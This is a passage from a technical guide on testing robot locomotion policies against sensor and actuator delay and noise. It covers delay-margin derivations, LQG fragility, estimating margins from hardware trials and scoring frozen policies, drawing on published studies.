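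Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to varying delays, but this part is less secure because their proof uses the same sensor delay for two successive observations, which leaves out the step-to-step change that defines jitter. Sensor jitter and actuation jitter also affect the robot differently. When readings arrive irregularly, the policy reuses some and misses others, but the robot still carries out every command once. When commands arrive irregularly, the robot carries out some of them twice and others never. The simulation should therefore add jitter where it occurs in the hardware.

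### Where practical tests break the equivalence

In the suite of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, the policy receives the reward r(s(t), a(t−n)) at step t under an actuation latency of n steps, but r(s(t−n), a(t)) under a sensor delay of the same length. In Walker2D this difference barely changes the return, because the action enters the reward only through the tiny torque penalty. It can still change what a policy learns, since the same forward motion is rewarded at a different step. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht show that late rewards do no harm in themselves if the calculation discounts them correctly, accounting for the lower weight that reinforcement learning gives to later rewards. However, if the rewards pass through a buffer, the last n are lost when the walker falls and the episode ends. In a test of a frozen policy, the experimenter should leave the reward undelayed.

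Locomotion policies often receive their own previous actions as part of the observation. UniLab's configuration for the G1 humanoid, for example, includes a history of them. A robot's computer has its last action available immediately, so only measured quantities should pass through the sensor buffer. Delaying the entire observation also delays the action history, while buffering the outgoing actions does not, so the two placements give the policy different information. Delaying the history is particularly harmful when its purpose is to compensate for the delay, because the policy then receives the wrong D actions. UniLab similarly advises leaving commands and reference motions undelayed unless they were delayed in training.

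The joint controller turns the policy's targets into torques by comparing them with the encoder readings, perhaps 1,000 times a second, which forms a second feedback loop inside the policy's own. Delaying the policy's observations is still equivalent to delaying its targets, because neither delay affects this inner loop. A motor delay affects both loops. Ten milliseconds is half a cycle for a policy that runs 50 times a second but ten cycles for the joint controller, which may start to oscillate even if the policy's targets are perfect. An experimenter who delays the targets to imitate a slow motor will miss this failure.

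When sensors have different delays, there is no single sum D. The experimenter can restore one by delaying the faster sensors' readings to match the slowest, but this makes every reading as old as the slowest sensor's. Alternatively, the experimenter can give the policy a longer history. *Networked Markov Decision Processes With Delays*, by Adlakha, Lall and Goldsmith, studies a central controller that receives delayed states from several subsystems, and gives an explicit bound on how many past measurements and commands the controller needs for optimal control.

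Software packages differ in what the buffer outputs before the first delayed value is available. Gymnasium's observation buffer returns zeros, which in Walker2D include a torso height of zero. Newton passes the current command through if its buffer is empty and uses the oldest available command if the buffer is partly full. After a reset, lav2 returns the latest observation, which prevents readings from the previous episode from carrying over into the new one.

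These choices matter most when the delay is long. If the command buffer starts with zero torques, the robot is limp until the first command arrives. An unsupported body can drop 4.5 centimetres in 96 milliseconds, but 1.8 metres in 600. A policy that could walk under the delay may then fail because of the first half-second. Starting the episode without delay and adding it once the robot is walking distinguishes this startup failure from an inability to walk under the delay, provided that the buffer has been recording from the start.

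### Slow motors

A motor's 20-millisecond lag can be a pure delay, where nothing happens for 20 milliseconds and then the full torque appears, or a slow response, where the torque starts to change at once but builds up gradually. The simplest model of a slow response applies the first-order filter already described for sensors to the command. Its time constant T is the time the torque takes to cover 63% of a sudden change, and equals 1/(2πf) for a cut-off frequency f. A pure delay of 20 milliseconds and a time constant of 20 milliseconds have nearly the same effect on slow movements, but their effects differ greatly when the command oscillates quickly.

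| Motor | Command at 5 Hz | Command at 25 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Pure delay of 20 ms | Trails by 36°, full size | Trails by 180°, full size |
| First-order response, T = 20 ms | Trails by 32°, 85% of full size | Trails by 72°, 30% of full size |

At 25 Hz, the pure delay delivers the opposite of the intended torque at full strength, while the slow motor delivers a weakened torque. Modeling a slow motor as a pure delay therefore makes a test too harsh for policies that use fast corrections, and modeling a pure delay as a filter makes it too lenient. Menlo's simulation has an explicit actuator delay and a separate motor model that includes friction and reduces torque at high speed.

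In a hardware log of one sudden command, the pure delay is the interval before any movement, and the motor response is the gradual rise after it.

### Latency and throughput

Latency is how old a command's information is when the command takes effect, and throughput is the number of new commands per second. The two can vary independently, because a computer that processes several observations at once can issue a command every 20 milliseconds even if each takes 60 milliseconds to compute.

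To simulate low throughput without extra latency, the experimenter accepts a new action only every n control steps and repeats it in between. With n = 5 in Walker2D, the policy issues 25 commands a second instead of 125. Each command takes effect immediately, but the robot then follows it for 40 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues use a random version, in which the simulator has a 30% chance of repeating the previous action at every step, though they did this to make the simulation less predictable.

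The choice of neural network affects both quantities. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 to cross obstacles using a depth camera. Its policy runs 50 times a second and its joint controller 1,000 times a second, so the policy has 20 milliseconds to compute each action on the robot's own computer. To process a history of ten frames, they compared Mamba, a network that carries a fixed-size summary of the past from step to step, with a Transformer, which relates the frames to one another. The Mamba version took 13.14 milliseconds on average, while the Transformer version took 23.07 and missed the deadline.

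The effect of those 10 milliseconds depends on how the robot schedules its commands. Suppose it sends commands only at fixed 20-millisecond intervals and processes one observation at a time. The Mamba version finishes within one interval, so each command is based on an observation that is 20 milliseconds old when the robot sends the command. The Transformer version needs two intervals, so the observation is 40 milliseconds old and the robot gets only 25 commands a second. If the robot instead sends each command as soon as it is ready and immediately starts on the next observation, the Transformer version has a latency of 23 milliseconds and issues about 43 commands a second.

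A simulator that pauses during computation would give both networks zero latency, so comparing their returns could favour the Transformer even if it were worse on the robot. A fair test delays each network's actions by its own measured inference time. The average time is not enough, because a network that averages 18 milliseconds could still often miss a 20-millisecond deadline. Liu and colleagues timed only inference, not the camera or the motors. They mention varying actuator latency in training, but their table of ranges has no entry for it, so a reader cannot tell whether the training covered a 13-millisecond delay.

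### Converting steps to milliseconds

Papers usually give simulated delay in control steps, but the length of a step varies widely between standard tasks. In Gymnasium, a step lasts 8 milliseconds in *Hopper* and *Walker2D* but 50 milliseconds in *Ant* and *Half Cheetah*, so a one-step delay is 6.25 times as long in the second pair.

| Delay | Hopper and Walker2D | Ant and Half Cheetah |
|---|---|---|
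| 1 step | 8 ms | 50 ms |
| 4 steps | 32 ms | 200 ms |
| 8 steps | 64 ms | 400 ms |
| 12 steps | 96 ms | 600 ms |

Wang and colleagues average their scores over these four tasks at each number of steps. Their result for 12 steps therefore combines a delay of about a tenth of a second in Hopper and Walker2D, which is plausible for a robot with cheap servos, with one of more than half a second in Ant and Half Cheetah. Testing all four tasks at 100 milliseconds would take two steps in Ant and Half Cheetah and twelve and a half in Hopper and Walker2D.

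Users can change the step length of a task by changing the frame skip, the number by which the physics step is multiplied. Farama's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends a step of 10 to 100 milliseconds for robots that users add themselves, a range that excludes the defaults of Hopper and Walker2D. Raising the frame skip lengthens every delay given in steps and lowers throughput.

The "zero delay" condition also differs between tasks. The simulator holds each command until the next one, so even without a buffer the torque is based on information that is on average half a step old. That is 4 milliseconds in Walker2D and 25 in Ant. Delays in milliseconds can be compared with those of hardware, but the same delay is harder to handle for a body that falls faster. The delay margin, the largest extra delay under which the control loop stays stable, takes this into account.

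### Measuring a robot's latency and sizing the sweep

UniLab advises recording the following in every control cycle on the robot:

- the time at which each sensor or estimator produced its value
- the time at which the policy received its input
- the time at which the policy produced its output
- the time at which the computer sent the command to the motors
- the action before and after any clamping or smoothing

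The differences between consecutive timestamps give the age of each reading, the inference time and the time spent preparing the command. Comparing the action before and after smoothing shows whether smoothing adds a lag that does not appear in the timestamps.

The timestamps don't cover the time between sending the command and the joint's movement, or any filtering inside a sensor before it stamps its data. To measure these delays, an experimenter can lift the robot off the ground, command a small, sudden change in one joint and record when the computer first receives an encoder reading that shows movement. This round trip includes actuation and sensing. Both times come from the computer's clock, so the motor doesn't need to be synchronised with it. By the equivalence result, simulating a fixed delay to the policy doesn't require dividing the round trip between actuation and sensing. Adding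 the inference time gives the total delay. Friction and slack in the gears can postpone the first visible movement, so the experimenter should repeat the measurement with larger changes and at different points in the control cycle. A camera needs its own measurement because its delay is usually longer than an encoder's.

Suppose the round trip takes 11 milliseconds and inference takes 13. The total delay of 24 milliseconds is three control steps in Walker2D but slightly less than half a step in Ant. If the slowest 1% of cycles take 35 milliseconds or more, a useful sweep would include 0, 12, 24 and 35 milliseconds, then continue upwards until the policy fails. The values up to 35 test whether the policy would tolerate this robot's delays, and the higher ones show how much more delay it could tolerate. In Ant, a sweep that jumps from zero to one step would skip the entire measured range.

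If the simulation already models the motor's slow response, the buffer should add only the pure delay, or the motor's lag will be included twice. The fixed-delay sweep also needs a second run that replays the recorded delays in their original order, since a policy that tolerates a steady 35 milliseconds may still fail when the delay changes from one cycle to the next.

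## Calculating how much delay and noise a controller can tolerate

For a simple enough system, we can calculate the delay at which the controller will fail before running a sweep. The calculation also shows that an excellent controller can be fragile even when the simulator is flawless.

### The delay margin of an unstable system

Consider a system with one variable,

dx/dt = a x + u,

where x is the deviation from a target, u is the control and a is a positive growth rate. With a = 5 per second, an uncorrected deviation doubles about every 139 milliseconds. A falling body behaves in much the same way. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, give the growth rate of a light upright stick as about √(g/l), where g is gravitational acceleration and l is the effective length. Five per second is therefore the rate for a stick with an effective length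 of 39 centimetres, and a shorter stick falls faster.

The controller pushes back in proportion to the latest reading it has:

u(t) = −k x(t−τ),

where k is the gain and τ is the total delay from sensing, inference and actuation. Without delay, the deviation shrinks at the rate k − a, so any gain above a stabilises the system.

To find the delay that destabilises it, try a solution of the form e^(zt). Substitution gives

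z = a − k e^(−zτ).

A solution decays if the real part of z is negative and grows if it is positive. With no delay, z = a − k, which is negative. As the delay increases, the solutions change continuously, so the system first loses stability when one of them has a real part of exactly zero. That solution is an oscillation of constant size, z = iω. Separating the real and imaginary parts gives

k cos(ωτ) = a and k sin(ωτ) = ω.

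Squaring and adding these equations gives ω = √(k² − a²), and the first then gives the delay margin:

τ* = arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²).

*Stability region and critical delay* (Nishiguchi, 2021) covers this system as a special case. Every solution decays if the delay is below the critical value, and at least one grows if the delay is above it.

The margin also has an upper limit of 1/a. If θ = arccos(a/k), then τ* = (1/a) × θ/tan θ. Because θ is smaller than tan θ, the margin stays below 1/a and approaches it only as k falls towards a. For a = 5 the limit is 200 milliseconds, but a controller close to it hardly corrects the deviation.

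### A better controller with a smaller margin

When a = 5, raising the gain k from 10 to 50 reduces the squared error added up over time, 1/(2(k−a)), from 0.1 to 0.011, assuming a starting deviation of 1 and no noise or delay. The higher gain would therefore score far better in a simulation without delay. However, it also reduces the delay margin from 121 milliseconds to about 30.

The same total can be calculated with delay. If the controller sends no command until the first reading arrives, the squared error is

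E = (ω + k sin(ωτ)) / (2ω (k cos(ωτ) − a)), with ω = √(k² − a²).

| Total delay | Squared error, k = 10 | Squared error, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.100 | 0.011 |
| 20 ms | 0.124 | 0.041 |
| 25 ms | 0.131 | 0.088 |
| 28 ms | 0.136 | 0.259 |
| 35 ms | 0.148 | Grows without limit |
| 100 ms | 0.636 | Grows without limit |

The higher gain remains the better choice for delays up to about 26 milliseconds, but it becomes unstable at about 29 milliseconds. It would still be the better choice on the example robot in the previous section, which has a typical delay of 24 milliseconds. It would be unstable if the delay stayed at 35 milliseconds, as in that robot's slowest cycles.

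A digital controller tolerates slightly less delay, because it holds each command until the next. At Walker2D's 125 decisions a second, the higher gain tolerates at most three steps of added delay, and the lower gain at most 14. At 50 decisions a second, the higher gain removes about 95% of the deviation in each step when there is no added delay, but one step of delay makes the controller unstable. One step of delay can therefore make a controller collapse even when it consists of a single number and the simulation has no contacts to exploit.

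### How the two gains respond to sensor noise

Suppose the controller receives 125 readings a second, each with an independent error of standard deviation σ. With no added delay, the noise makes x fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.29σ at the lower gain and 0.53σ at the higher. The commands fluctuate much more, by about 10σ and 57σ. On a physical robot, these rapid changes would heat the motors and wear the gears even if x stayed within bounds.

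A constant bias of b in the readings shifts the resting point by k b/(k−a), which is 2b at the lower gain and 1.1b at the higher. A test with only bias would therefore favour the higher gain, the opposite of a test with only white noise.

Delay and noise also make each other worse, an effect that does not show up if they are only tested separately. For white noise, a 20-millisecond delay raises the variance of x by 24% at the lower gain but nearly quadruples it at the higher gain.

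Some amplification is unavoidable. Leong and Doyle prove that, for a system with growth rate p and total delay τ, every linear controller amplifies sensor noise at its worst frequency by a factor of at least

e^(pτ).

For p = 5 per second, the factor is at least 1.1 with a delay of 20 milliseconds and at least 2.7 with a delay of 200 milliseconds. For human stick balancing, assuming a delay of 0.3 seconds, it is at least 2.6 for a stick with an effective length of one metre and at least 4.5 for one of 39 centimetres. Anyone with an extendable pointer can check that the shorter stick is harder to balance.

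### What memory can add

The limit of 1/a applies to controllers that respond in proportion to the latest reading. A controller with memory can tolerate more delay. *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (Middleton and Miller, 2007) derives limits for all linear time-invariant controllers, which apply the same linear rule to past readings and commands at all times. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) restates the limit for a system with one real unstable growth rate a as 2/a, or 400 milliseconds in the example. Middleton and Miller construct a controller that comes arbitrarily close to this limit, but they warn that its other margins may be poor and do not intend it for practical use. For unstable systems in general, the largest delay margin that a linear time-invariant controller can achieve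 is still unknown. Earlier work has shown that controllers whose rule varies over time can make the margin as large as desired.

These limits apply to a single controller that has to work at every delay from zero up to the maximum. A constant, known delay is easier to handle, because an action history lets the controller predict the present state:

x(t) = e^(aτ) x(t−τ) + the accumulated effect of the commands since t−τ.

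The prediction also multiplies any error in the old reading by e^(aτ), the same factor as in Leong and Doyle's bound.

Motor strength sets a separate limit. If u cannot exceed U in either direction, the system can recover only while x is smaller than U/a. A sudden push that creates a deviation x₀ grows to x₀ e^(aτ) before the first response to it takes effect, so recovery requires

x₀ < (U/a) e^(−aτ).

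With a = 5, a delay of 200 milliseconds reduces the largest recoverable push to 37% of its undelayed size, and 400 milliseconds reduces it to 14%.

### Why other stability margins can mislead

Control engineers also describe tolerance with two older measures. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the strength of the control can change before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag, as an angle, that the loop tolerates at its crossover frequency, where a signal that travels once round the loop returns at its original size. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives the conversion to time:

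delay margin = phase margin in radians / crossover frequency in radians per second.

If the loop has several crossover frequencies, the delay margin is the smallest of the resulting values.

| | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest stable fraction of the intended gain | 50% | 10% |
| Phase margin | 60° | 84° |
| Crossover frequency | 8.7 rad/s | 49.7 rad/s |
| Delay margin | 121 ms | 30 ms |

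The higher gain is more robust by the first two measures, but its delay margin is only a quarter as long as the lower gain's. This is because a given delay causes almost six times as much phase lag at its higher crossover frequency. *Adaptive Control* recommends a delay margin of at least one sampling period, which would be 8 milliseconds in Walker2D and 20 milliseconds for a policy that runs 50 times a second.

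Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, note that a system with large gain and phase margins can still become unstable after an arbitrarily small simultaneous change in gain and phase. They use the disk margin, which allows for simultaneous changes.

### Optimal controllers without guaranteed margins

Both gains in the example belong to a family of optimal controllers called linear quadratic regulators. Such a controller receives the exact full state and minimises the total of q x² + r u² over time, where q and r are the prices of error and effort. For the one-variable system, the best gain is

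k = a + √(a² + q/r).

Weighting error 2,000 times as heavily as effort gives k = 50, and k approaches 10 as the weight on effort becomes much larger than the weight on error. In continuous time, every regulator of this kind has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees and stays stable if the control acts at any strength from half the intended level upwards. No fixed delay is guaranteed to be safe for all of them, because a large enough weight on error makes the delay margin arbitrarily short.

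When the state can't be measured exactly, the optimal controller for a linear system with Gaussian noise combines the linear quadratic regulator with a Kalman filter, which estimates the state by correcting a model's predictions with each new measurement. This combination is called linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control. In 1978 John Doyle showed by counterexample that it has no guaranteed stability margins.

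His example has two variables, an unstable system and a sensor that measures only one of the variables. Let m be the actuator's true strength divided by the strength that the controller assumes. Stability requires

m < 1 + 1/(d f),

where d increases with the strength of the random disturbances and f increases with the price of error. If both are large enough, an actuator that is slightly stronger than expected destabilises the loop. The filter predicts the effect of each command from the assumed strength, so a wrong value corrupts the very estimate on which the next command depends.

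### The same fragility in a learned policy

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, turned Doyle's example into a reinforcement learning task. They sampled the system every 0.1 seconds and gave the policy only the noisy measurements. The policy had an internal memory and four adjustable parameters. To find the parameters with the highest expected reward, they took 100 gradient steps from each of 30,000 random starting points.

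| | Cost | Stable range of actuator strength | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG controller | 137,300 | 98.02% to 100.07% | 0.07° |
| Learned policy | 148,800 | 96.33% to 101.09% | 0.33° |

The learned policy came within 8.3% of the optimal cost, but an actuator 1.1% stronger than in training would make it unstable. The optimal policy was even more fragile. Venkataraman and Seiler calculated the reward and its gradient exactly instead of estimating them from simulated trials, so inaccurate training data cannot have caused this fragility. For the same reason, the experiment does not show what a standard algorithm would learn from limited data.

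In a second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, policies with similar nominal costs had very different margins. Over 25 training runs, the cost ranged only from 0.0075 to 0.0085, against an optimum of 0.0072. The disk margin ranged from 1.013 to 1.31, which means the least robust policy could tolerate a 1.3% increase in control strength and the most robust a 31% increase.

Venkataraman and Seiler's remedy is to vary the actuator's strength during training. The simulator multiplies each command by 1 + δ, where δ is a random number between −b and b, and training maximises the average reward over both these variations and the noise. They tried values of b up to 0.4 in both examples. As b increased, the disk margin rose but performance in the unperturbed system got worse, so an engineer can use b to choose how much performance to give up for a larger margin.

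Training with stronger random disturbances did not have this effect. In Doyle's example, both stronger disturbances and heavier penalties on errors made the margins smaller. A random push enters the system from outside, whereas a change in actuator strength alters how the system responds to the policy. Training with pushes alone may therefore leave a policy highly sensitive to errors inside the loop.

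Junnarkar and colleagues guarantee a required disk margin for a neural network controller. After each reinforcement learning step, their method checks whether it can certify that margin and, if not, replaces the network with a nearby one that it can certify. This requires a linear model of the system, with mathematical bounds on whatever the model leaves out. For delay in particular, *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* concludes that most methods still lack formal guarantees of stability.

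### Estimating a delay margin from trials

Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, estimate the delay margin without a model. Their test system is a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to keep a pendulum upright at its end. The procedure for one controller is as follows:

1. Choose a list of delays in increasing order.
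2. Reset the system close to its balanced position and run the controller with a delay from the middle of the list.
3. Count the run as stable if, after an initial settling period, the system stays within set bounds. For the pendulum, a run lasted five seconds, and during the last second the arm had to stay within 8 degrees of its target and the pendulum within 4 degrees.
4. Repeat the run. The delay passes only if all five runs are stable.
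5. Move to a longer delay after a pass and a shorter one after a failure, halving the remaining range each time.
6. Test controllers with good margins again in longer runs, to remove any that diverge slowly.

With 16 delays, the search takes about four rounds, or 20 runs. The estimate has no formal error bound. With only five runs at each delay tested, a controller that fails 10% of the time at some delay still has a 59% chance of passing all five.

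Halving the range also assumes that a controller that fails at one delay will fail at every longer one. This is true of the one-variable example, but it need not be true of a policy trained for a constant delay of 40 milliseconds, which may predict too far ahead when the delay is 10 milliseconds. For such a policy, an experimenter should test every delay on the list.

Turchetta and colleagues used these estimates to choose controllers. Their method, multi-objective Bayesian optimisation, builds a statistical model of how the controller's four gains affect performance and margin, then uses it to decide which gains to try next. The result is a set of controllers in which higher performance always comes with a smaller margin. From each set, they picked a controller that balanced the two.

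Five controllers were trained in simulation for each of three objectives, and every controller was run five times on the physical pendulum under each condition. A run failed if the pendulum tilted by more than 20 degrees.

| Failure rate on hardware | Performance only | Performance and delay margin | Performance and gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified hardware | 80% | 32% | 0% |
| Added motor noise | 80% | 20% | 0% |
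| Added sensor noise | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Pendulum 2 grams heavier | 100% | 84% | 0% |

Selecting controllers for either gain margin or delay margin helped, although those selected for delay margin still failed in most runs with the heavier pendulum. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that gain margin worked better because its estimates were less noisy. The controllers were simple linear rules for a system without foot contacts, so policies can fail often after transfer even when they are not complex enough to exploit contact physics.

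They also trained two controllers directly on the hardware. With 9 grams added to the pendulum, the controller trained only for performance failed in all five runs, while the one also trained for gain margin failed in none. With 5 grams and both kinds of noise added, neither failed, and the performance-only controller had the better return.

### From linear systems to walking

Linear results describe small deviations from a fixed posture or a steady motion, so they apply fairly well to a robot standing with its feet planted. Treating the body as a point mass on a light leg gives a growth rate of 3.1 per second for a centre of mass one metre high and 5.7 per second for one at 30 centimetres. The values of 1/a are then about 320 and 175 milliseconds. These values help in choosing the range of delays to test, but a particular policy may fail at a much shorter delay, as the controller with the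 higher gain did in the example.

Learned controllers can follow the linear predictions closely near an upright posture. In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained neural network policies to balance a one-metre pole on a simulated cart. Each policy received a history of position estimates for a single point on the pole. Lowering that point makes the pole's motion harder to infer and raises the minimum noise amplification predicted by Leong and Doyle's theory. Xu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each condition and estimated positions from either depth images or noisier colour images.

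| Height of the visible point | Minimum noise amplification | Success with exact readings | Success with depth images | Success with colour images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 0.9 m | 2.0 | 100% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.8 m | 2.8 | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 0.7 m | 3.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The amplification figures come from applying Leong and Doyle's formula, without delay, to the masses and lengths in the experiment. Success fell as the minimum amplification rose, and the fall began at a lower minimum when readings were noisier. Amplified sensor noise cannot explain the complete failure at 0.7 metres with exact readings, but training may have failed there. Xu and colleagues found that learning also slowed as the visible point moved down, and suggest that only nearly optimal policies earn an informative reward in the harder conditions.

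Linear stability also doesn't show how far a system can stray from equilibrium and still recover. Xu and colleagues tested controllers designed by classical robust-control methods on the same task. In one condition, with the visible point at 0.9 metres and depth images, half of the trials lasted three steps or fewer, while at least a quarter lasted the full 500. These controllers balanced the pole from small starting angles but failed almost at once from larger ones.

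Walking departs further from the theory because its equations change whenever a foot lands or lifts. An impact can change the joint velocities within milliseconds, and a foot can push on the floor but not pull. A walker may be unstable during every step and still recover by placing the next foot well, so a margin calculated for one stance could underestimate how much delay or noise the gait tolerates. It could also overestimate this, because a late command may leave the leg in the wrong position when the foot lands, even if each stance has an ample margin.

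Estimation from trials still works in this setting because Turchetta and colleagues' procedure requires only a definition of success. For Walker2D, success could mean staying upright for all 1,000 control steps at 80% or more of the undelayed speed. The experimenter should start the delay at different points in the gait, since a delay that is harmless in mid-stance may cause a fall at touchdown.

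## Testing a trained policy without retraining it

Published results differ on how fragile frozen policies are, partly because experimenters run and score the tests differently. Some learned policies lost much of their return when a single sensor reading was wrong, while a stair-climbing policy trained on exact readings kept climbing when every distance measurement was noisy.

### Running the sweep

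The experimenter fixes the network's weights and the statistics that normalise its inputs, then evaluates the policy at each level of noise or delay. Many policies choose their actions partly at random during training, and the experimenter should keep this randomness either on for all levels or off for all levels. Running the perturbation code with its level set to zero should reproduce the nominal return. If it doesn't, the code is changing something besides the noise or delay.

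Each fault should have its own sweep before any are combined. Combinations are most informative at levels where each fault alone does little harm. Suppose noise alone and delay alone each leave 90% of the score. If their effects were independent, the two together would leave about 81%. A result of 40% would mean they reinforce each other, as they did for the high-gain controller in the linear example.

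Every level should use the same policies, starting positions and random draws, so that only the size of the noise changes. The noise needs its own random number generator, because otherwise switching it on would also change the starting positions. This pairing makes differences easier to measure. If A and B are the returns at two levels, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If both returns have a standard deviation of 500 and their correlation is 0.8, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 316 with pairing and 707 without it, so pairing needs a fifth as many runs for the same precision. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) shows that, in simulations that involve learning, this gain depends on a positive correlation between the paired outcomes. Two walking episodes can diverge soon after the noise starts, so in a locomotion test much of the correlation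 probably comes from using the same trained policy at both noise levels.

The test also needs several independently trained policies, since training the same algorithm from another random seed can produce a different gait. Running more episodes with one policy doesn't reveal these differences. Suppose the score has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between policies and 30 between episodes of the same policy. Testing 5 policies for 100 episodes each gives an average with a standard error of 9.0 points. Testing 20 policies for 25 episodes each takes the same 500 episodes and nearly halves the standard error, to 4.7 points.

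### Scoring the curve

Many locomotion tasks give a reward for every step on which the robot stays upright, which can hide a collapse in performance. In an invented example, a four-legged robot that is hard to tip over earns 1 + v per step, where v is its forward speed in metres per second, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. A policy that picks small random torques keeps the robot upright and earns about 1,000 per episode, even though it makes no forward progress.

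| Invented example | Mean speed | Return | Share of nominal return | Share after subtracting the random policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 2.0 m/s | 3,000 | 100% | 100% |
| σ = 0.1 | 1.2 m/s | 2,200 | 73% | 60% |
| σ = 0.2 | 0.6 m/s | 1,600 | 53% | 30% |
| σ = 0.3 | 0.1 m/s | 1,100 | 37% | 5% |
| Random policy | 0 m/s | 1,000 | 33% | 0% |

The last column uses the formula

retained score = (R(σ) − R_random) / (R(0) − R_random),

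where R(σ) is the return at noise level σ. At σ = 0.3 the robot has almost stopped, yet it still collects more than a third of its nominal return. The corrected score of 5% matches the loss of speed.

The correction works here only because the random policy also gets the reward for staying upright. In Walker2D, a random policy falls almost immediately and scores close to zero, so subtracting its score changes little. A walker that froze in place under noise would still score about 1,000. For such tasks, the experimenter should subtract the score of a robot that stands still, or score distance and falls separately.

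A useful summary of the curve is the half-loss level, the noise or delay at which the corrected score falls to 50%. Interpolating between the rows of the table gives σ = 0.13, whereas the uncorrected returns would give 0.22. The experimenter should calculate the half-loss level for each policy and report the spread, because an average score of 50% can mean that every policy lost half its score or that half of the policies failed completely. If a policy never loses half its score, its half-loss level is above the largest value tested. The report should still show the whole curve, since two policies with the same half-loss level can perform very differently at the noise level of the actual robot.

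### When a single reading goes wrong

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, compared learned policies with a controller that uses no observations. It moves each joint i towards a target position given by an oscillator,

q_i(t) = a_i sin(θ_i(t) + φ_i) + b_i.

The amplitude a_i, phase shift φ_i and offset b_i are constants. The phase θ_i advances at one rate while the sine is positive and at another while it is not, so a leg's swing and stance can last different lengths of time. All joints share these two rates. An optimiser searched for the constants that gave the highest return. The finished controller has about a dozen parameters, and a computer could calculate all of its target positions before the robot starts to move.

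The system still contains some feedback, because the joint controller that turns these targets into torques reads the joints' actual positions and velocities. Raffin and colleagues treat this controller as part of the environment, so they add no noise to its readings. The oscillators are therefore immune to observation noise by construction, but that immunity would not extend to a faulty joint encoder.

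They compared the oscillators with four learning algorithms on five MuJoCo tasks. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) train neural networks, while Augmented Random Search (ARS) trains linear policies. Each had a million simulated steps, and the experiment used 10 random seeds. The average returns without noise were:

| Task | SAC | PPO | DDPG | ARS | Oscillators |
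|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 | 1,235 |
| Half Cheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 | 2,400 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 | 1,241 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 356 |
| Walker2D | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 | 444 | 1,508 |

SAC beat the oscillators by a wide margin in every environment except Swimmer. PPO's results for Hopper and Walker2D are identical, including the standard errors, so one may be a copying mistake.

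Raffin and colleagues then corrupted only the first number in the observation, either by adding Gaussian noise of increasing size or by replacing it with a constant 0 or 5. SAC's performance fell rapidly in both cases. ARS and PPO were the most robust of the learning algorithms, but they also got worse. The oscillators were unaffected. Their scores did fall in a separate test, in which the researchers pushed the robots with forces of 5 newtons about 50 times per episode, because a controller without sensors cannot respond to a push.

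In Walker2D the first number is the height of the torso. An episode ends well before that height reaches 0 or 5, so the policy never encountered those readings in training. A neural network's response to such a value is largely arbitrary, which may explain why one bad input hurt performance so much.

To test whether the policies needed this reading, Raffin and colleagues retrained SAC with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.2) added to the reading. The new policies coped with the noise, and the researchers conclude that these policies had learned to ignore the reading. This makes sense for Walker2D, because the torso's height follows from the joint angles and the body's tilt whenever a foot is flat on the ground. The reading is exact during ordinary training, so nothing discourages a policy from relying on it. Raffin and colleagues also cite the oscillators as evidence that the reading is unnecessary,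 but on most tasks the oscillators show only that a robot can reach a moderate return without it.

The original SAC policies therefore depended on a reading that the task did not require. A frozen-policy test can show that a policy depends on a reading, but not whether the task requires it. It also does not show that SAC had exploited the simulator, since a policy with a realistic gait could also depend on an unnecessary reading.

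The scoring also complicates the comparison. Raffin and colleagues set a random policy's score to 0 and the oscillators' score to 1. In Ant, a robot that stands still for a whole episode gets a return of about 1,000, while a random policy gets a negative return because its torque penalty exceeds the reward for staying upright. If noise made a SAC policy stand still, the policy would lose more than three quarters of its return but still score above 0.8.

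### The same comparison on a robot

Raffin and colleagues also trained SAC and the oscillators in simulation to make a cat-sized quadruped with springs in its joints move forward as fast as possible. The simulation modelled the springs but not the motor dynamics, and they trained without noise or other randomisation. The policy received joint positions and velocities and issued target positions 60 times a second. They then ran each controller on the physical robot for ten episodes.

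| | Simulated speed | Speed on the robot | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s | 5% |
| Oscillators | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s | 65% |

They attribute SAC's failure to rapidly changing commands, which made the robot move jerkily and can damage its motors. The simulation's lack of motor dynamics fits this explanation, because it lets a simulated joint follow commands that a physical motor cannot. The oscillators produce smooth commands by design but still lost about a third of their speed. Observation errors cannot have caused that loss, because the oscillators receive no observations.

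SAC thus did worse than the oscillators in both the sensor test and the robot test, but probably for different reasons. Testing one observation channel could not have revealed the problem with the motors, and it gives little evidence about other channels. Noise in joint velocity, for example, might do more harm than noise in torso height, which physical robots often cannot measure directly.

### Noise in terrain readings

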